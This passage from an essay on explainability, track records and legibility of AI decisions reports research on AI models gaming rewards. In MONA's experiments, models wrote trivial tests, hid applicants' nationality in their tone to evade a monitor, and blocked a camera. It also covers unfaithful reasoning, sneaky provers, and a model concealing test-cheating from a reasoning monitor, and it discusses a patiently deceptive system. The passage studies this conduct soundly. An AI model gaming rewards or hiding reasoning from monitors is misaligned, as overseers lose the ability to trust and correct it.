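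She also discusses COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a three-rule model was about as accurate. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS's longer questionnaire also creates more chances for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

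An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in the model only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin is equally critical of adding a second model to explain a black box. If the second model agrees with the first 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users don't know which ones. She gives an example in which maps show the regions of a husky photo that an image classifier relied on. The map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". A judge or doctor who accepts a decision because of such an explanation has learned very little about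 how the system reached it.

The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence than it looks that requiring explanations loses no insight. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that, judging by its documentation, people could understand it if the company published it. Three rules that match the accuracy of a secret questionnaire may not match that of a large neural network. Her finding that standard machine learning methods predict rearrest no better than simple ones is more relevant. But both of her examples involve predicting familiar events from records people already keep. When an AI system proposes a new kind of particle accelerator, there may be no simple model of the same task to compare it with.

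Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions, but only where an understandable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the understandable alternatives are. A hospital would then know how many correct diagnoses it gives up by insisting on a model it understands. She said she had not yet found a high-stakes use that needed a complete black box, but her rule would allow a black box in such a case.

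### Training systems to stay within what people understand

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies the same caution during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards,

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward. MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's approval:

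r(s, a) + A(s, a).

Here A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help, made without seeing its results. She can ask the agent to explain the step before she decides, which would bring the explanation test into training almost unchanged. *MONA* warns that this gives the agent more opportunity to win approval for a bad step.

Farquhar's group tested MONA in three settings. In one, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An automatic grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that did little more than pass them. It received high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA received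 lower rewards but wrote better programs. The researchers ran each training method ten times.

In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that whether an applicant's cash flow was positive or negative matched the right answer 70% of the time, while nationality matched it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced scores higher than anyone could reach without knowing nationality, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The model had learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and wrote that an identical English applicant's "extremely low margin needs careful consideration". When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance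 fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and its performance did not fall sharply after the switch.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned one point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a block go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera's view and pushed both blocks in for two points. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but they still found a planning distance at which it succeeded without cheating.

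These results show that MONA can prevent cheating that the overseer fails to notice. They don't show how many good strategies it loses, because the researchers built each setting around a bad strategy that the overseer would miss. The researchers acknowledge the loss, and think something like move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with MONA to reach. In January 2025 they intended the method for far more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of the time, whose mistakes could do only limited damage.

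The agent can still become better than its overseer. If a chess coach rates each position by how well she would do from there, an agent that always moves to the position she rates highest will play at least as well as she does, and better if she tends to overlook moves whose results she would rate highly. Farquhar's group proves a general version of this, assuming exact ratings and perfect training. The agent gives up only the moves whose value the coach cannot see even after they are played.

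Letting the overseer see how things turn out might recover these moves, but at least in the loan experiment, using outcomes to judge a step also brought back the cheating. The researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model would make after reading the rewritten application, and the agent soon went back to hiding nationality in its tone.

### Experts who cannot explain themselves

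A strict rule against unexplained decisions would also apply to people. A hospital that followed it would have to ignore the neonatal nurses who recognised infections before blood tests detected them. Few defenders of the rule would want this, so they need to explain how a nurse's judgement differs from a machine's.

People who would trust the nurse but not the machine can point to several differences between them. Blood tests soon show whether the nurse was right, and she wants the baby to live. Lazar uses the same two features to explain why opacity is tolerable in medicine. Her suspicion usually leads to an extra test or a course of antibiotics, which does limited harm if she is wrong. She also works on one ward, whereas a flawed model could make the same mistake in every hospital that buys it. None of these differences is about explanation, so anyone who accepts the nurse's judgement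 because of them has agreed that something else can sometimes take an explanation's place, and would have to accept a machine that met the same conditions.

The argument from owed reasons applies more evenly to people and machines, and Vredenburgh directs it at human bureaucracies as well as algorithms. Lazar answers the objection that human minds are opaque too by pointing out that an official can say what evidence she used, which procedure she followed and whether she treated similar cases alike, without knowing everything that went on in her head. A social worker might sense that a child is in danger as reliably as the nurse senses an infection. Her feeling would be a good reason to visit the family again the next day, but a court should not take the child away because of it until she can say what she saw.

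## The case for trusting a record or a check instead of an explanation

A hospital that acts on a neonatal nurse's unexplained suspicion trusts her because blood tests have usually proved her right. Some people extend this reasoning to decisions in general. They think a person can endorse the source of a decision, or a procedure for checking it, without understanding the decision. The source might have a good track record, the decision might come with a certificate, or people might be able to try it out first.

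A track record requires many earlier decisions with known outcomes, in cases similar to the new one. Agreement with experts is a poor substitute for outcomes. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' judgement. Durán suggests that the system was reliable only in some places. That may be right, but a system that was better than the local doctors would also have disagreed with them, so only the patients' later health could show whether the system or the doctors were right.

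A certificate is useful only if a simple procedure can check it and it proves what people want to know. Proof that a bridge meets its load limit is little use if the limit is wrong. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich makes a similar point about Lean, which will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35 but not that a theorem is interesting. Many important claims cannot be fully certified. Logic alone cannot prove that a drug will help a patient, because that also depends on facts about her body.

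A trial tests the decision itself, so it doesn't require a history of similar cases. Suppose a program tells a delivery firm to send out its vans at odd times, and nobody can see why. The firm could pick 20 of its 40 depots at random, use the new times there for a month and compare the number of late parcels with the number at the other 20. This works if the firm can measure the result and go back to the old times. But it could miss a harm that appears later or that nobody counts, such as drivers resigning after six months of strange hours. Some decisions, such as removing an organ, cannot be reversed for the patient.

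### Knowledge from processes nobody can follow

Scientists faced a version of this problem before modern machine learning. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if she does not know everything about the process that is relevant to knowing its result. It is essentially opaque if, given her nature, she could never know all of this. Most simulations are opaque in practice because they run too many calculations too quickly for any group of people to follow. Humphreys concludes that many fields of science now have "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities", and asks how people can evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

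A decision can be explainable even if the process that produced it is opaque. A program might find the factors of 8,051 by a process nobody can follow, but a schoolchild could still check the answer by multiplying them. A decision from an opaque process fails the explanation test only if nobody can give good reasons for it afterwards.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, try to show how people can know things through an opaque process. They start from reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup from a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup tomorrow likely, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Under Durán and Formanek's version for simulations, computational reliabilism, researchers may believe a simulation's results if the simulation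 is reliable, even though they can't inspect every step.

They list four grounds for thinking that a simulation is reliable:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness.* Researchers see whether models built in different ways agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which followed individual people while the other divided the population into regions, gave nearly the same date for its peak. They differed by 5% to 10% on how many people it would affect.
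- *A history of successes and failures* with the methods used to build the simulation.
- *Expert knowledge*, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Each ground for trust must itself be reliable. For example, a simulation that needs random starting positions gives untrustworthy results if its random-number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of justification ends. Explanations have the same problem, since a doctor who explains a diagnosis relies on textbooks and laboratories she has not checked herself.

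Verification is harder for a neural network than for a simulation. An engineer can check whether a program solves the equations for air flowing over a wing, but there are no such equations for a network trained to find fractures in X-rays. In his 2025 chapter, Durán extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and groups the signs of reliability into three types: technical performance, the use of sound scientific concepts and expertise, and scrutiny by wider communities.

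Durán uses a network built in 2016 to illustrate why performance isn't enough. Two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, designed it to identify criminals from their faces, using more than 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still thinks the network's output gives nobody good reason to believe that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, which the network did not take into account.

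Durán's verdict on the face classifier is convincing, but his standard could lead people to reject insights that accepted theory can't explain, if an AI system has to fit that theory before they trust it. Relying on a track record was supposed to avoid this problem. Durán leaves some room for such insights because he treats no single sign of reliability as decisive.

### Burge on computer proof

In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and used a computer to check them, because the calculation was too long to do by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this made mathematics partly empirical. In his view, people who believe the theorem rely on evidence that carefully written programs give true answers, much as they rely on evidence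 that a thermometer works.

Tyler Burge rejected this view in 1998. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof often relies on her memory of having proved an earlier step. She may trust that memory without testing it first, unless she has reason to think it has failed. Burge thought people could trust a computer's proof in the same way. This is plausible for Appel and Haken's program because they knew what it was doing in each case, and it did what they would have done with enough time.

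The argument does not extend to a neural network that only outputs the claim that all 1,834 cases pass. Nobody would know how it had examined any of them, so people could rely only on its track record on other problems. But if the network also produced a formal proof, a simple program could check each step as a mathematician would. People would then be trusting the checker, whose method they understand, and wouldn't need to follow how the network had found the proof.

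### Following a better judge

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a reason to follow somebody whose directives you don't understand. In *The Problem of Authority*, he revises and defends his "service conception", which justifies an authority by what it does for the people who follow it. Normally, someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by working things out yourself. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, has a reason to get well. If he would recover more reliably by following a pharmacist's instructions than by following his cravings, Raz's condition favours the pharmacist, even if Lonnie can't follow her explanation.

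Raz also requires, as *The Service Conception* explains, that acting on the right reasons matter more in the case at hand than deciding for yourself. A matchmaking program might choose a better husband for you than you would, but you could still have good reason to choose your own.

It is also not enough for an authority to make better decisions than you if you have no way of knowing that it does. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* describes and criticises Raz's further condition that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. For an AI system, people would have to base those beliefs on records, certificates and trials.

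Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how far a person should defer to a system that has proved more reliable than she is. One answer, which he traces to Raz and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, is that its judgement should replace hers completely. Suppose a system and a doctor each judge whether X-rays show a fracture. The system is right 95% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree on about 230, and the system will be right in about 190 of those. The doctor will be right about 950 times if she always follows the system, but only about 875 times if she settles each disagreement by tossing a coin.

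Overruling the system improves the result only if the doctor is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. Lange therefore thinks she should normally defer, but should withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

- The case lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
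- She has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

She may find the last of these hard to recognise. If she can't tell what the system considered, she may not know whether it took account of the patient's recent fall. Lange suggests giving the system the missing information and asking again. He also thinks few current AI systems meet his conditions for deference, although narrow medical-imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical testing.

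Other recent work also supports deferring to AI only under certain conditions. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) holds that an AI's reliability gives people a reason to act on its output, though later evidence can defeat that reason. It counts complementarity, in which a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, as one sign of reliability. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) says users can legitimately treat a chatbot as an authority on a task such as summarising a consultation, if they know that it reorganises the text it receives without checking whether the text is true or complete. They would then need an explanation of what the system can and can't do, but not of each answer.

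### How much 3,000 successes show

The rarer the mistakes are supposed to be, the longer a track record has to be. Suppose a company claims that its X-ray program makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 scans. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n correct scans in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. To support the claim at 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

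The company therefore needs about 3,000 scans without a mistake. If the program makes one mistake, the company needs about 4,740 scans in total. As a rough rule, n scans without a mistake support an error rate below 3/n, so a claim of less than one mistake in a million would need about three million scans without a mistake.

The 95% figure describes how demanding the test is, not the chance that the company's claim is true. If 100 companies submitted programs that each made exactly one mistake in 1,000 scans, about five would still pass.

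The calculation also assumes that the scans are independent. If the 3,000 scans are ten near-identical images from each of 300 patients, they provide little more information than 300 scans would. The record would then support an error rate below about 1%, rather than 0.1%.

Even 3,000 independent successes say little about unusual patients. The table divides an imaginary record of 3,000 scans, all read correctly, into overlapping groups.

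| Group | Scans in the record | Highest error rate still compatible with the record (95% confidence) |
|---|---:|---:|
| All patients | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Children | 300 | 1% |
| Patients with metal implants | 30 | 9.5% |
| Patients with a rare bone disease | 3 | 63% |
| Patients scanned on a new type of machine | 0 | 100% |

The record alone is consistent with any error rate on scans from the new machine. If one scan in 100 next year comes from that machine and the program gets all of those wrong, its overall error rate will be at least 1%, ten times the company's limit. Programs that play games better than any person have also failed in unusual positions.

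### Which earlier cases count

A child with a metal implant belongs to at least three of the groups in the table, and each group supports a different level of trust in the program. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, raises the same difficulty about comparing AI systems with doctors. A system might do better than doctors across the whole population but worse in the local community or among patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison. He concludes that doctors cannot yet use computational reliabilism to decide what to do when they disagree with an opaque system.

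A narrower group resembles the patient more closely but contains fewer cases. To choose a group well, the hospital needs to know which features affect the program's error rate. Metal might be one of them, but the patient's surname almost certainly isn't. Knowing which features matter is a small part of explaining how the program works, so relying on a track record still requires some understanding. The hospital can sometimes gain that understanding by collecting more scans and comparing error rates between groups, without learning why metal causes errors. This is much harder for a proposal that resembles nothing in the record.

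The program may also change, partly because developers update systems as patients, equipment and record-keeping change. An update can improve average accuracy while making some answers worse. Hatherley discusses a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version is right about 970 of 1,000 patients and the new one about 980. All 20 of the new version's mistakes could be on patients the old version got right, which would give a score of 950/970, or about 98%. A doctor who had learned when to trust the old version could wrongly trust the new one on those 20 patients. Other researchers have found that the joint performance of people and AI systems can drop sharply after an update.

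Human experts may also change their advice from one year to the next. Hatherley replies that a doctor can usually ask a colleague why she has changed her mind.

### When the stakes rise

A system's record on small decisions may not predict how well it will do on large ones. A trading program can make money for years with small sums because its trades hardly affect prices. With a thousand times as much money, its purchases would push prices up before it had finished buying. The program would follow the same method, but in conditions that its record doesn't cover.

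A more worrying possibility is that the system behaves well until it has something important to gain by behaving badly. Some swindlers repay several small loans promptly in order to get a large one. How much a clean record should reassure a lender, or anyone else, depends on this relation:

odds of good faith after the record = odds before × (chance of a clean record in good faith ÷ chance of a clean record in bad faith).

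A long record of success is excellent evidence against carelessness but almost no evidence against patient deception. A careless system that fails 1% of the time has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of 3,000 successes in a row. But suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that an AI system is waiting for a decision important enough to exploit. Such a system would produce the same clean record on small decisions as an honest and capable one, so after 3,000 successes the chance that it is waiting is still 1 in 10.

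Testing the system on decisions that look important would help if it could not distinguish the tests from real decisions. A trial can expose a plan that does harm at once, but a deceptive system could propose one that does well for a month and fails later. Certificates are much less vulnerable to deception because a valid proof remains valid whatever its author intended. Someone still has to check that the system proved the claim people wanted and not a slightly different one.

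### Whether this is still endorsement

People who rely on a record can say that they still apply the explanation test, but to the source rather than to the decision. A patient who takes lithium because of its trial results understands why she should trust the drug, but not how it works.

However, her agreement no longer helps separate good decisions from bad ones. If she trusts an AI system because it is right 99% of the time, she will accept its next recommendation whether it is to operate or to wait. In the earlier cost model, she endorses correct and wrong decisions at the same rate, so e equals a and the explanation test has no advantage. The record gives her an estimate of p, the share of the system's decisions that are correct. Defenders of the test objected that nobody could know p for decisions that nobody can check. A record answers that objection where outcomes eventually become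 known and future cases resemble past ones. She can then weigh p against the harm a mistake would do and decide whether to follow the system at all.

Certificates and trials can still stop individual bad decisions, even ones nobody understands. A checker rejects a proof with a faulty step, and the delivery firm drops the new departure times if more parcels arrive late. These checks can therefore do part of the job that the explanation test was meant to do.

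None of them gives people the reasons that Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe them, even if the system is right 99% of the time.

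## The case that explanation catches up

Some people think few correct decisions will remain unexplained forever, because researchers can find better explanations and listeners can learn new concepts. The neonatal nurses' skill, for example, was unexplained at first but later became the basis of a training programme. On this view, the explanation test mostly delays the use of correct decisions, and the remedy is to explain them faster.

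The wait can still be long. Suppose a system makes 100 correct decisions a year that nobody can yet explain, and researchers explain 60 a year, oldest first. Every decision is eventually explained, but after ten years 400 are waiting, and a new one will wait more than six years. To keep the wait from growing, researchers would have to explain decisions as fast as the system makes them.

### Why not the move I expected?

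A complete explanation of why a delivery route is best would compare it with millions of others, but the driver only wants to know why she shouldn't take her usual road. The answer may be that the bridge on it closes at four.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what the system chose and Q is what the person expected. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in the social sciences, people ask only for contrastive explanations and find complete ones too burdensome. *Explainable AI* (2017), citing the philosopher Peter Lipton, adds that the explainer can answer fully without knowing every cause, because they need to understand only the difference between the two cases. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), however, notes that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations must be contrastive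 and thinks traditional theories can handle those that are.

A contrastive answer may be enough to pass the explanation test. The driver is choosing between the system's route and her own, so she can endorse the system's route once she knows it is better than hers, without knowing whether it is the best of all. This greatly weakens the objection that some grounds are too long to follow, provided the difference between the two options can be explained briefly.

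In chess, the difference between two moves may appear only many moves later. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) examines what becomes true after the engine's move but not after the alternative, and checks whether the ideas in an explanation still hold in new continuations. Explanations from eight language models often relied on surface features of the position. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes explanations that include moves a person would find tempting and follow them far enough to show what goes wrong. These explanations compare only the lines they include, so they give evidence for preferring a move but don't prove that it is better.

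Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, compared kinds of AI explanation in an experiment with 628 people who had to recommend exercises. Some saw the usual explanation, which lists the reasons for the AI's choice. Others saw how that choice differed from the one a person would probably make. The second group became better at making such decisions alone, and their decisions were no less accurate. Contrasts with a randomly chosen alternative seemed to teach people less, though the difference was only marginally significant. The experiment measured only short-term learning.

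A system can also mislead through its choice of foil. A salesman can make a five-year warranty on a cheap kettle look good by comparing it with having no cover, when the customer's real alternative is to buy another kettle if this one breaks. The person who has to endorse the decision should therefore choose the foil.

### Sharing the work and teaching the listener

An argument with 1,000 parts may be too long for one person, but 100 people could check ten parts each while others checked that the parts fit together. False alarms then become a problem. If checkers wrongly object to 1% of sound parts, a perfectly sound argument will attract about ten objections, and the chance that it attracts none is

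0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%.

If one objection were enough to reject an argument, almost every long argument would be rejected, so somebody has to review the objections. That is manageable if there are only ten. But nobody has then followed the whole argument, and whoever endorses it is trusting the checkers.

Teaching instead expands what the listener can understand. A child who learns division can then use the leap-year rule, and in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) grandmasters studied concepts drawn from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. But teaching can take years, and it changes the person whose agreement the test requires. If an AI system has been Fred's only teacher for ten years, his agreement may show only that the teaching was one-sided.

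AI systems can also help people examine an argument. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's criticisms. Larger models wrote better criticisms, and size improved their criticisms more than their summaries. If this trend continues, AI help with checking will improve along with the systems that need to be checked.

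Another proposal is debate, in which two systems argue for different answers and a person judges. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites mixed results from earlier experiments. One team found that debates between people did not make judges more accurate when time was short. Another found that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

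### From a tired rater to an ideal judge

All these methods give the endorser more time, ability or help, and the explanation test does not specify how much she should have. The table shows what four versions of the test would involve for 1,000 decisions, assuming 1,600 working hours a year.

| Endorser | Work for 1,000 decisions | Correct decisions rejected | How people learn the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
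| Tired rater, one minute each | 17 hours | Most that are hard to explain | Ask her |
| Specialist, eight hours each | 5 people for a year | Those that need longer study or unfamiliar concepts | Ask her the next day |
| Team with AI help, 1,000 hours each | 625 people for a year | Those that defeat the team | Wait for its report |
| Ideal judge with unlimited time | Nobody can do it | Few or none | Guess |

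The tired rater is easy to consult and her verdict is always clear, but she rejects nearly everything that would make a very capable system worth having. Nobody can consult the ideal judge, who resembles Railton's A+, so somebody has to predict what he would say. If the AI system makes that prediction, people still have to accept something unexplained, which is now a claim about the judge instead of a decision. They also can't check the claim against past verdicts, because no ideal judge has ever given one.

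A judge with unlimited time could trace each multiplication in a neural network that reads X-rays and still have no reason to think its diagnosis was right. He would know how the network reached its answer, but he would also need to know what makes that answer a good one.

People could instead run a slow version of the test on a few decisions to measure how well a quick version works. A hospital might pick 20 of the 1,000 decisions at random, give each to a team for 1,000 hours and compare the team's verdicts with the specialist's. If they agreed on all 20, the hospital could be 95% confident that they would disagree on fewer than about 14% of such decisions. That is a loose limit, and the comparison would not detect correct decisions that both the specialist and the team reject. But the hospital can measure how often the specialist disagrees with the team, which it cannot do with the ideal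 judge.

### Prover-verifier games

Developers can also train the system to write so that the checker can follow it, rather than change the checker. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, provided the first measured case of training for legibility. They began by rewarding a language model only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. According to *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

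The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier built with about a thousandth of the computing power. The verifier scores each solution for how likely it is to be correct. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect ones that do. If V′ is a solution's score minus the average for its batch, the reward is

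- V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role;
- −V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role;
- −1, if V′ is zero or less.

A helpful prover therefore loses a point for a correct solution that convinces the verifier less than average.

In each round, the researchers trained a verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and then trained the prover against it. Old tricks stopped working, and the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions.

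Seventy-five people made 15,983 judgements of sample solutions, with 45 seconds for each. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct.

This legibility reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the trained prover's accuracy at 60%, against 80% for the model rewarded only for correct answers. This gap is an example of the hidden loss that training on approval can cause.

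The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier with a tenth of the usual computing power led to weak provers and poor solutions. When the verifier had as much computing power as the prover, the provers were strong but people found their solutions hard to judge. Kirchner and colleagues say their training settings may partly explain these results, but they also suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check solutions at all. If so, some endorsers would reject a correct decision however well a system explained it.

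In a pilot study, however, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the model's training went on. The pilot had only ten participants, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. The researchers call it potentially flawed. If the effect is real, training a model in this way to write clear solutions also makes its wrong solutions more convincing.

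The method also needs problems with known answers and reasons that people can write down. Kirchner and colleagues mention recognising a face as a case where people can't write down their reasons. The mechanic who judges engines by ear is a similar case.

### What legibility has cost since

To avoid the loss of accuracy, Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, only to get answers right, and another, the translator, to turn its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the solver and translator together on 56.9%. A single model trained with a version of the original game was right on 22.3%. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the single model had no separate space to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

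In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a "speaker" model writes out its reasoning and three "listener" models see only the first part. The speaker earns a reward whenever a listener continues the reasoning to the same answer. Training on this reward alone lowered the accuracy of two models by an average of 3.2 and 2.2 percentage points. Adding separate training on correct answers made both models more accurate than they had been at the start, but they were still about 1 and 1.5 points less accurate than models trained only for correct answers.

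More accurate models also tend to write reasoning that is less useful to weaker models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and asked weaker models to finish the problems using only part of that reasoning. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the usefulness of its reasoning was −0.39. The most accurate model came 11th for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the four most accurate, came first. Its reasoning was long and repetitive, which would be a bigger problem for a person with 45 seconds to read it than for a computer.

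In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue that limiting "language drift" unavoidably lowers the maximum reward a model can achieve. They measure drift by how far the probabilities a model gives to reasoning and answers depart from those in human writing. They prove that, whatever limit developers set, a higher one would allow a higher maximum reward.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because drift can come entirely from the answers. Suppose people solving a certain problem reach the right answer 90% of the time. A model reasons in exactly the same words but gives the right answer with probability q. Its drift is

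0.9 ln(0.9/q) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − q)).

This is 0.37 when q is 99.9% and 1.06 when q is 99.9999%, and it grows without limit as q approaches 100%. The model has become more certain, but its reasoning is as readable as before. Sullivan and Koller reply that this is still drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, if a model wrote typical human reasoning and then gave the right answer, its words would no longer have their normal meaning. This is a fair point about problems beyond human ability. But Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem does not show how much reward developers must give up to keep reasoning readable, and they have not yet tested the theorem experimentally.

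Researchers trained three small models on maths problems in two ways, by rewarding correct answers and by having the models imitate worked solutions. For two of the models, rewarding answers produced reasoning that other models found harder to follow. The third could already solve many of the problems and showed almost no such effect. If larger models behave the same way, their reasoning will become hardest to read on new kinds of problem, where people would most want to learn from it.

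### When the explanation is not the reason

An explanation can be clear, true and persuasive without being the basis of the decision. Suppose the pneumonia network that predicted a lower risk of death for asthmatic patients recommends sending one of them home. An attached language model generates the explanation that her temperature and blood pressure are normal. This is true, and a doctor might well agree. But the network relied on her asthma, which the explanation omits, so the doctor has no chance to object to its use.

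Sivakumaran's group measured something similar by adding a hint to questions, such as a user's remark that he thinks the answer is A. Before training, models mentioned the hint in 45% to 76% of the cases where it changed their answer, depending on the model and the question set. Training for both clarity and correctness raised this range only to 49% to 80%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen reasons for the new answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it.

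Kim and Lee's translator does not solve this problem. They call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the same answer as the solver. Their translations did so 99.8% of the time, but a translation could reach the same answer by completely different reasoning.

This doesn't matter for a claim that people can check directly, like the factors of 8,051. Kirchner and colleagues accordingly judge legibility by whether people can check a solution, regardless of how the model reached it. This works when the explanation is a complete argument for the decision. But in the doctor's case, normal temperature and blood pressure are not enough to show that the patient can safely go home, so the doctor is also trusting that the network weighed everything else sensibly.

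An explanation can also become easier to follow by leaving out the hard part. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures both the legibility of a model's written reasoning, meaning whether a person can follow it, and its coverage, meaning whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on both, but the researchers warn that the method does not test models that deliberately evade scrutiny.

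People may not notice what an explanation leaves out. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated the full reasoning of the model R1 as less faithful than summaries of it or explanations written afterwards. The full reasoning was also the hardest to understand, so they may have mistaken clarity for faithfulness. A better check is to ask someone to reach the conclusion from the explanation alone. This person should not be too expert, because an expert may fill a gap without noticing it.

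Training can restore some of the missing steps. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, first trained a model to shorten its reasoning, which lowered its combined score for legibility and coverage on a set of science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then rewarded it according to

log P(output | its own reasoning) − log(average P(output | each sampled line of reasoning)),

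where P is the probability the model gives to its output on the same question. If the reasoning is only decoration, the output is equally likely whichever line of reasoning comes before it, and the reward is zero. The new training recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the savings in length. An AI judge gave the scores, so the result does not show that people would find the reasoning easier to follow.

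The same group also tried a version of the new training on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide this in its reasoning. Before the training, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of the model's cheating solutions. After it, cheating solutions made up 27% of the total, down from 86%, and the monitor caught 37% of them.

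## What players learned from unexplained moves in Go and chess

Go and chess players have spent years studying computer moves that once baffled them, and they can now use stronger programs to check how good those moves were. If people can usually explain good decisions given enough time, players should by now be able to explain most of the good moves.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, lost the first game of his match against AlphaGo. Nearly an hour into the second game, AlphaGo, playing black, placed move 37 in a largely open area on the right-hand side of the board.

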